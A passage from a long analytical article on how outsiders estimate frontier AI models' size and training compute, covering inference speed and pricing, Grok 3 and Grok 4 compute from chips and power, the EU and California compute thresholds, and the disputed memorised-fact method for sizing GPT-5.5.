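The 200 billion figure for GPT-4o therefore doesn't independently support Erdil's estimate, and may be a copy of it. The 175 billion figure for Claude differs from his by a factor of 2.3, but there is no sign that it came from a measurement. The team also doesn't seem to have checked the model details closely. They give GPT-4o mini the version name "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", which belongs to the full GPT-4o, and they group Gemini 2.0 Flash with models of 100 to 300 billion parameters without giving a count for it. None of this affects their medical results. This is the second case, after the withdrawn 20 billion figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which Microsoft researchers repeated a public guess and readers mistook it for inside knowledge.

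### One model at two speeds

Since February 2026, Anthropic has sold some of its models at two speeds. Fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Anthropic says it runs the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in capabilities. An outsider who didn't know that and applied the square-root rule would conclude that the standard version was about six times as large as the fast one.

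Prices would be just as misleading. Willison (2026) dates the launch of fast mode to 7 February, with Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that fast mode cost $150 per million output tokens and standard mode $25. Fast mode was half price until 16 February. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged $50 for fast mode and still $25 for standard, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, a page on the website FindSkill. Fast mode had gone from six times the standard price to twice the standard price for the same gain in speed. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* page also listed the option for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

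Standard prices also change for reasons that outsiders can't see. Claude Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as the Opus model before it, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic may have made the model smaller, but it could also have moved to cheaper chips, used larger batches or accepted a lower margin.

Measured speeds are steadier, with Artificial Analysis recording Opus 4.5 at 49.6 to 54.1 tokens per second on three cloud services and at 45 to 49 in another set of measurements. Differences that small would change a size estimate by less than 1.5x. Opus 5 runs at 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The two models might be similar in size, or Anthropic might choose its hardware and batch sizes to reach about 50 tokens per second.

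Newer hardware has also raised the limit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips, each of which reads about 8 TB per second. Ignoring communication between chips, the system could read 5.8 TB per token at 100 tokens per second, more than 20 times as much as eight H100s. At 4 bits per parameter, that would allow more than 11 trillion active parameters, so the bandwidth limit rules out almost nothing unless the outsider knows which chips the seller uses.

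Timing a whole answer can underestimate a reasoning model's speed, because the model also generates hidden reasoning tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a model that generates ten hidden tokens for every visible one takes 55 seconds to produce a 500-token answer, so it appears to generate only about nine tokens per second. Timing the visible text from when it starts to appear avoids this error. Some chat products also choose between models for each request, as ChatGPT did when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, so an average over many answers may mix several models. Requesting a named model through the API mostly avoids this.

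The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Build Fast with AI, a company that sells training in AI, reports that Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 35% more tokens than its predecessor. At the same price and speed per token, Opus 4.7 would cost up to 35% more and take up to 35% longer to write the same text.

### What response times can still reveal

In 2026 Epoch AI measured how the wait for the first token grows with the length of the prompt. In a standard Transformer, every token attends to all the earlier ones, so that part of the work grows with the square of the length. Epoch AI fitted curves to the waiting times of two OpenAI and two Anthropic models and calculated how many seconds another 10,000 tokens would add:

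| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.071 | 0.216 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.136 | 0.324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.218 | 0.218 |

As prompts get longer, processing time grows almost linearly for the Claude models but faster than linearly for the GPT models. Epoch AI concludes that full attention contributes much less to Claude's processing time than to GPT's. The result is clearest for Sonnet, because the Opus measurements were noisy. Prices are consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. But Epoch AI cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect costs.

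These measurements are informative because they compare a model with itself at different prompt lengths, so the seller's margin doesn't matter and the hardware matters less. But they don't give the number of parameters. Opus 5 takes 1.7 times as long as Sonnet 5 to process each additional token, which could mean that it has 1.7 times as many active parameters or, equally, that Anthropic gives each Opus request fewer chips.

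## Grok, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: training compute from chips, time and power

Outsiders can't see which chips answer a customer's request, but the clusters that train the largest models are harder to hide. They cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a small city, and some owners boast about them. Elon Musk's company xAI has been unusually talkative about Colossus, the computer in Memphis on which it trained its Grok models. With a chip count and a training period, an outsider can apply the hardware formula from the first section:

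**training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation**

ImageGPT's training compute was easy to estimate because OpenAI had published the chip-days. For Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, outsiders had to piece together the inputs from posts and press reports.

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that Colossus had come online that weekend with 100,000 H100s, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). If the main run could not start before then, it had at most about 170 days before the release. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose all 100,000 chips ran for 135 days, until mid-January, at 40% utilisation:

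**100,000 × 135 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

That equals Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, but the match proves little because the 135 days and the 40% are just plausible values that happen to produce the same figure. Epoch AI says only that it used training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and Musk.

Other evidence points to a lower figure. R&D World reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that includes the H100), which is 83 days on 100,000 chips. At 40% utilisation that comes to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Musk also said that xAI had pre-trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵, so ten times that is 3.0 × 10²⁶. (R&D World adds that Musk thought the real multiple might be closer to 15, which would give 4.5 × 10²⁶,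 but in its account the multiple compares Colossus with xAI's previous computer, not the two training runs.)

To get 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of 200 million GPU-hours, the chips would have to sustain 65% of their peak 16-bit speed, well above the usual 30–50%. The estimates fit together better if xAI did much of the training in 8-bit precision. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so the required utilisation would fall to 32%.

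### The inputs that matter most

The next table starts from the calculation above and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Grok 3's training compute (FLOP) | High / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 83 to 170 days | 2.8 × 10²⁶ to 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.0x |
| Number format | 16-bit to 8-bit | 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.0x |
| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.7x |
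| Chips | 100,000 throughout, or 200,000 for the last 45 days | 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3x |

The compute estimate depends most on training time and number format. The format's effect is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because chips tend to reach a lower share of their 8-bit peak speed than of their 16-bit peak.

Sources also disagree on the chip count. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives 200,000 H100s, which would double the estimate if they had all run from the start. But Musk said in his September post that the expansion to 200,000 chips was still a few months away and would include 50,000 H200s, so the extra chips could have joined only for the later part of the run.

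None of this changes the order of magnitude. Even 83 days at 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers gives 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times the leaked figure for GPT-4.

### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a separate analysis, it started from Grok 3's training resources, made an assumption about how far xAI had scaled them up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. At about $2 per H100-hour, that would cost $490 million. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant.

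Dividing the FLOP by the H100-hours gives a utilisation of 57% of the 16-bit peak. This is again above the normal range, so Epoch AI may have assumed some 8-bit training for both models.

Reinforcement learning makes the calculation less reliable. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But the amount used for Grok 3 is unknown, so the amount for Grok 4 can't be calculated from this ratio.

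Utilisation is also much harder to guess for reinforcement learning. The model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating text leaves chips idle while data arrives from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

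A month on 100,000 H100s comes to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 10% and 2.6 × 10²⁴ at 1%. So if a developer says it spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the resulting estimate depends heavily on whether the developer counted chip-hours or operations.

### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI discloses less about its hardware than xAI does, so estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are further apart. The benchmark-based estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware estimate mentioned in the section on Ada and Davinci was 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 30–50% utilisation, that gives 9 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

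Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) argued that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute with each generation. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that trend would have put GPT-5's pre-training at 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a better use of money. Until about September 2024, most developers spent roughly 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New post-training methods then let a model match the performance of one with about ten times as much pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give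 the same performance. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more testing, compute for experiments and high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

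The argument is plausible, but most of it concerns why OpenAI would have chosen a smaller training run. It includes little direct evidence that OpenAI did so and no FLOP figure for GPT-5.

Epoch AI's argument is weakest on the amount of reinforcement learning. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from $2 million in September 2024, two such increases would bring spending to $200 million by May 2025, three months before GPT-5's release. Post-training alone would then cost as much as pre-training the larger model in Epoch AI's illustration. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI having run into the obstacles it describes, such as too little data and too little time for experiments. Low utilisation supports the conclusion somewhat, because a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys fewer operations than a dollar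 spent on pre-training.

The claim also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### From megawatts to chips

When a developer announces no chip count, outsiders can work from a site's power supply. Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits. Permits may list the generators at a site, and images can show its substations and cooling equipment. A power figure then leads to the number of chips:

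**chips = site power / (power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead)**

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by a server overhead of 1.82 to account for processors, network equipment and other hardware around the chips, because Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts while the chips alone draw 5.6. It then multiplies by a facility overhead to account for cooling and losses in the power supply, using 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's figures for its own data centres. Each H100 therefore needs about 1,376 watts of site power, and a 100-megawatt site can run about 73,000 of them.

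Epoch AI used overheads of 2.03 and 1.2 for Grok 4. With those, 100 megawatts would run only about 59,000 H100s. The difference is a factor of 1.24, which is small for this field.

Confusing a site's capacity with its consumption would be a bigger mistake, because chips draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average during training. If the 100 megawatts came from an electricity bill instead of a permit, the site would have room for about 97,000 H100s by the first set of overheads.

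The type of chip can matter more than any of this. When the type is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a cluster's speed from the performance per watt of the chips the cluster most likely uses. For clusters planned several years ahead, it assumes that performance per watt will improve by a factor of 1.26 each year.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the disclosures to H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same combined speed:

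| End of year | Power capacity | Epoch AI's estimate, in H100-equivalents | H100s by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 145,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 436,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,381,000 |

The H100 formula gives too high a figure for 2023, presumably because OpenAI still used many older chips, and too low a figure for 2025, when it had newer chips that do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's 90% range for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million, so the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.4 even when power is disclosed.

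Estimates for Chinese data centres need the same care. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips, so an estimate of its computing capacity based on figures for Nvidia's chips could be badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Tennessee.

### How much of the capacity goes into one model?

If OpenAI had put all its end-of-2024 computing capacity into a single training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would have used 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The low end of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of that. OpenAI also needed capacity to serve customers and run many experiments.

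Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Because the two companies publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the compute of each final training run and convert it to dollars. They matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, since developers pay for a model's compute months before its release. The figures for OpenAI come from an earlier estimate based on press reports and are less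 certain.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's.

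These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does.

A lab's total computing capacity is still far larger than the compute it uses to train a single model. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If final training runs took the same share of research spending as in 2024, they would account for roughly 5% of all its compute. An outsider who assumed that all of OpenAI's compute that year went to training one model would then overestimate that model's compute about twentyfold, or more if OpenAI trained several models.

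The capacity of one site is an even less reliable guide, because a developer can split a training run across several. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 because the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). A data centre's capacity therefore limits how much compute it can contribute to a model, but not the model's total.

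### Above or below the legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". California's 2025 frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Judging whether a model exceeds either threshold requires the error range of the compute estimate as well as the best guess.

Each of Epoch AI's confidence grades has a 90% range. An estimate is "confident" (within 3x) if the developer has reported all the details, or all but the utilisation. It is "likely" (within 10x) if more details are ambiguous. Epoch AI's example is a medical model trained for a week on one V100, where the unknown number format alone could change the estimate by 4x. If the analyst has only credible ranges for unreported training time and hardware, the estimate is usually "speculative" (within about 31x).

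A "likely" estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a range of 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶, which is too wide to establish whether a model exceeds the EU or California compute threshold. If the errors follow a log-normal distribution, the model has about a 69% chance of exceeding the EU threshold and a 13% chance of exceeding California's.

For the whole 90% range to fall on one side of a threshold, the best guess has to be:

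| Grade | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | over 3 × 10²⁵ | over 3 × 10²⁶ | under 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁷ | under 10²⁵ |
| Speculative | over 3.1 × 10²⁶ | over 3.1 × 10²⁷ | under 3.2 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative", which presumably correspond to the three grades. Its estimate for Grok 3 is high-precision at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model exceeds both the EU's and California's thresholds even if the estimate is three times too high. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is low-precision at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range that includes both thresholds. The hardware estimate would put GPT-4.5 above the EU's threshold and probably above California's.

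The grades are rough. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is graded low-precision in the list but speculative in the documentation, so its margin could be 10x or 31x. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶, is graded speculative, and a 31x margin would run from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. That narrower range is entirely above the EU threshold, while the 31x range extends below it.

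The legal definition of training compute may also differ from an outsider's. California's law includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A model could therefore exceed the legal threshold even if its main compute figure in the database is below that threshold.

### Counting the largest models

The list covers models up to about mid-2025 and includes 33 trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

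Eight of the 33, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. If the labels correspond to the grades, only Grok 3, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth have a 90% range entirely above 10²⁵, while the low end of Grok 2's range falls right on the threshold. Requiring the entire range to be above the threshold is too strict for a model like Nemotron-4 340B, because Nvidia published its parameter count and dataset size, and a 3x margin is far too wide. But most of the closed models are on the list because they probably exceed the threshold.

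Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The projections are extrapolated from trends in investment and model releases, so they don't identify which models have passed the threshold.

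In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate in the fourteen months after Grok 4's release would have taken the largest run from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth has slowed, or developers have done larger runs that outsiders haven't been able to measure.

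The leading developers had enough chips for larger runs. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five of them were using at the end of 2025, and how much training compute each could have applied by devoting all of it to one 90-day run, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Most compute in one 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
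| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

All five could have used several times Grok 4's compute in early 2026, but the table doesn't show whether any of them did. SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest, probably because, as Epoch AI notes, a lot is known about the Colossus data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wide ranges because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and other products.

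## GPT-5.5: estimating size from what a model has memorised

Estimates of training compute don't reveal the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, proposed estimating total size from the number of obscure facts a model can recall. In the first version of his paper, he estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then reran his code with corrections and got 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion.

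### Facts that have to be stored

A model can work out 17 × 24 without having memorised the answer, but it can't work out when Eliot, a small town in Maine, was founded. Unless it stored the year, 1810, during training, it has to guess. Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that memorised facts like this set a minimum on a model's size. Better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but it can't compress a fact that doesn't follow from anything else.

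*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, 2024, a different Li) used controlled datasets of facts, such as the capital of the USA, and found that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits of memory. A later study that the other Li cites found about 3.6 bits, so the usual range is 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, so a model that stores 2 bits per parameter needs four or five parameters to store a founding year.

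This minimum alone is useless for estimating the size of large models, because the answers to all of Li's 1,400 questions, at nine bits each, would fit in about 6,300 parameters. But the questions are a sample, and a model that answers more of them correctly has presumably also memorised more of the similar facts that weren't tested. Researchers can therefore estimate its size from how many parameters open-weight models with similar scores usually have.

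Larger models should do better on rare facts in particular, because a model needs more capacity to retain something it has seen only a few times. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found this pattern in a different kind of knowledge, references to scholarly papers. Recall followed an S-curve when plotted against a combination of model size and the amount of training text on the topic. This combination accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 dense models.

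The frequency of a fact in the training data is also a problem for the method, because a developer can improve recall by training on more text about a subject without adding parameters. In Li's results, models are more accurate on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, probably because citations keep repeating publication dates. They are less accurate on the founding years of towns, which may appear only in the history section of a Wikipedia page.

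### 1,400 questions in seven tiers

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by giving them to six reference models of increasing size. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the models could answer went into tier 7.

| Tier | Reference model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
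| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year did Hunan Normal University open? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year did the journal *Cancer* first appear? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year did settlers found Eliot, Maine? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unknown | In what year did the Museu da Misericórdia open? |
| 7 | none | Into what body of water does the Bolshaya Khopa flow? |

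GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but most were easy, because a model can only write questions about facts it has memorised. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote 345 questions about computer scientists. Each of these asks for a researcher's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model gets half a point if it names only the field, which it might have guessed.

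In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with another AI model as the judge. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then averaged the seven tiers. Accuracy on a single tier follows an S-curve as models grow, but the seven curves rise at different sizes, so their average is close to a straight line:

**accuracy = slope × log₁₀(parameters) + intercept**

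Li fitted this line to 89 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. It had an R² of 0.917, meaning that size accounted for about 92% of the variation in the models' scores. He then used the line to estimate closed models' parameter counts from their scores.

For MoE models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41 in the revised paper. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the experts, and it is why Li estimates total size.

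The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters with reasoning on and 8.8 trillion with it off. The higher estimate had a 90% prediction interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion.

### Raising negative scores to zero

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reproduced these numbers from Li's published code, then noticed that the code didn't match the paper. Li had written that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero.

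Suppose a small model gets 5 of a tier's 100 hard questions right, gets 75 wrong and declines the other 20. It scores −0.70, which the code changes to 0. Large models make fewer wild guesses and seldom have negative scores, so the change mostly raises small models' scores and flattens the line.

On a flatter line, the same lead in accuracy implies a bigger lead in size. In the revised paper's figures for a penalty of one point, accuracy rises by 16.5 points for every tenfold increase in parameters with the zero floor, and by 29.5 points without it. A ten-point lead therefore implies 4.0 times as many parameters with the floor and 2.2 times as many without it.

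Sturgeon and Chan also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. About two-thirds of these were about researchers who share a name with another researcher. The rest included a question on the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer.

With both corrections, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop from 8.8 trillion came from the scoring, because removing the floor alone lowered the estimate to 1.9 trillion. They warned against treating 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate, and took the drop as a sign that the method depended too much on the analyst's choices.

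Their version isn't obviously better. It matches the description in Li's paper, but nothing in that description shows that negative scores measure knowledge more accurately. R² fell to 0.815 and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7, so the corrected line was worse at predicting known model sizes.

### Li's reply and the revised paper

Li accepted the criticism. He said that he had produced the paper, code, questions and website with AI agents in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them. He recalculated GPT-5.5's size under different combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models and got estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models and that he should have published a range.

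The revised paper, from the summer of 2026, drops the penalty, so a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. No tier can then have a negative score, and the question of a floor disappears. Li also removed 89 faulty questions and calibrated on 93 models. The new equation, with parameters in billions, is:

**parameters = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)**

GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raises the estimate by about 16%.

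The change in scoring explains only part of the drop from the first version. Li had already tried scoring without a penalty in his reply, and got 7.6 trillion. According to the revised paper, removing the faulty questions moves individual estimates by less than 5%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from changes to the calibration set or from new test runs. The paper's abstract still gives the R² and the number of models from the first version.

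### Why the high R² didn't settle the answer

The revised paper reports what would have happened under other scoring rules, using the same calibration models and the cleaned questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² | 90% interval, factor either way | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none possible | 0.910 | 3.20x | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | raised to zero | 0.936 | 2.64x | 4.1 trillion |
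| 0.25 | kept | 0.931 | 2.74x | 3.0 trillion |
| 0.5 | raised to zero | 0.935 | 2.65x | 4.6 trillion |
| 0.5 | kept | 0.905 | 3.32x | 2.2 trillion |
| 1 | raised to zero | 0.934 | 2.68x | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | kept | 0.830 | 5.35x | 1.5 trillion |

Two of these rules fit the known models almost equally well, with R² values of 0.910 and 0.905, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of 2.1. We therefore can't use the known models to decide which rule to apply to an unknown one. Li chose no penalty because it leaves the analyst fewer settings to adjust, even though a small penalty fits slightly better. That is a sensible reason to trust the analyst, but it isn't evidence that the estimate is right.

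R² also looks impressive partly because the calibration models differ so much in size. Almost any test of knowledge can distinguish a model with 135 million parameters from one with a trillion. Among the 41 MoE models alone, R² is only 0.67, and most leading closed models are probably of this type. (Calibrating on those 41 would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 5.5 trillion.)

In leave-one-out cross-validation, Li's median error was 1.48x, and 86% of the estimates were within 3x of the actual size. But some errors were very large. Li's method estimated Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion parameters and the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion.

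Li also excluded from the 93 some models he or she considered outliers because they refused too often or because later training had damaged their recall. Such models are easy to spot when their size is public. A closed model with the same problem would just get a wrong estimate, so the error range for closed models is probably wider than the one measured on the 93.

GPT-5.5 is also outside the calibrated range. Only a few calibration models have about a trillion parameters or more, and the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. At 4.7 trillion, GPT-5.5 would be almost three times as large.

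Judging by the scores, the line may not continue straight that far. GPT-5.5 gets 67% on tier 6 and probably about 25% on tier 7, so it must average about 97% on the first five tiers. Nearly all further progress has to come from the last two. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size added only about 8 points on tier 6 and 2 on tier 7. For the line to stay straight, accuracy on these tiers has to start rising much faster beyond the range of the calibration models. GPT-5.5's score on tier 6 suggests that accuracy does rise faster, but it doesn't show how many parameters that took.

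Li built Tier 6 from questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered correctly. This inflates Gemini's score, and the paper's first version put the model at 41 trillion parameters. The revised version leaves the Gemini 3 models out of its main table.

### Did Claude Opus shrink?

Li's revised estimates for Claude Opus without reasoning look odd at first:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
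| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Taken at face value, the estimates would mean that Anthropic cut the model's size by more than 80% in two releases. Li attributes the drop to the later versions refusing to answer much more often. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can raise a score but never lower it, so a model that often refuses scores lower than one that knows as much but always guesses.

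Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and be unsure about the other 40. If the first refuses all 40, it scores 60%. If the second guesses and gets 10 right, it scores 70%, and by Li's equation it appears to have more than four times as many parameters as the first. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second model's 30 wrong answers would lower its score to 40%, and it would appear to be the smaller model.

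Models differ widely in how often they guess rather than refuse. When GPT-4.1 doesn't answer correctly on the three hardest tiers, it gives a wrong answer 98–99% of the time. For Claude models the average is 11%. Deducting one point for each wrong answer, and raising negative tier scores to zero, cuts the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion parameters and raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion. The first version of the paper used that rule and estimated Opus 4.7 at 3.6 trillion parameters, above Opus 4.6 at 2.4 trillion.

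The effect is even stronger in the Sonnet line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% and Sonnet 4 only 51.1%, which would mean a 22-fold reduction in size. But on tier 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Li treats size estimates for models that refuse this often as lower bounds.

Refusals may still not fully explain the Opus results, since nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a model that refuses knows the answer. Li also compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to rare questions. Unrelated models almost never make the same mistake, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions they both got wrong, so they probably share most of their weights. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had no wrong answers in common out of 15. The sample is small, but it suggests that Anthropic retrained the model between versions, in which case it could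 also have changed the model's size.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning can't add facts to a model's parameters, but it can help the model recall facts already stored there. It can also make the model more cautious. Li compared 30 models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 points, enough to increase a size estimate by a factor of about 1.4.

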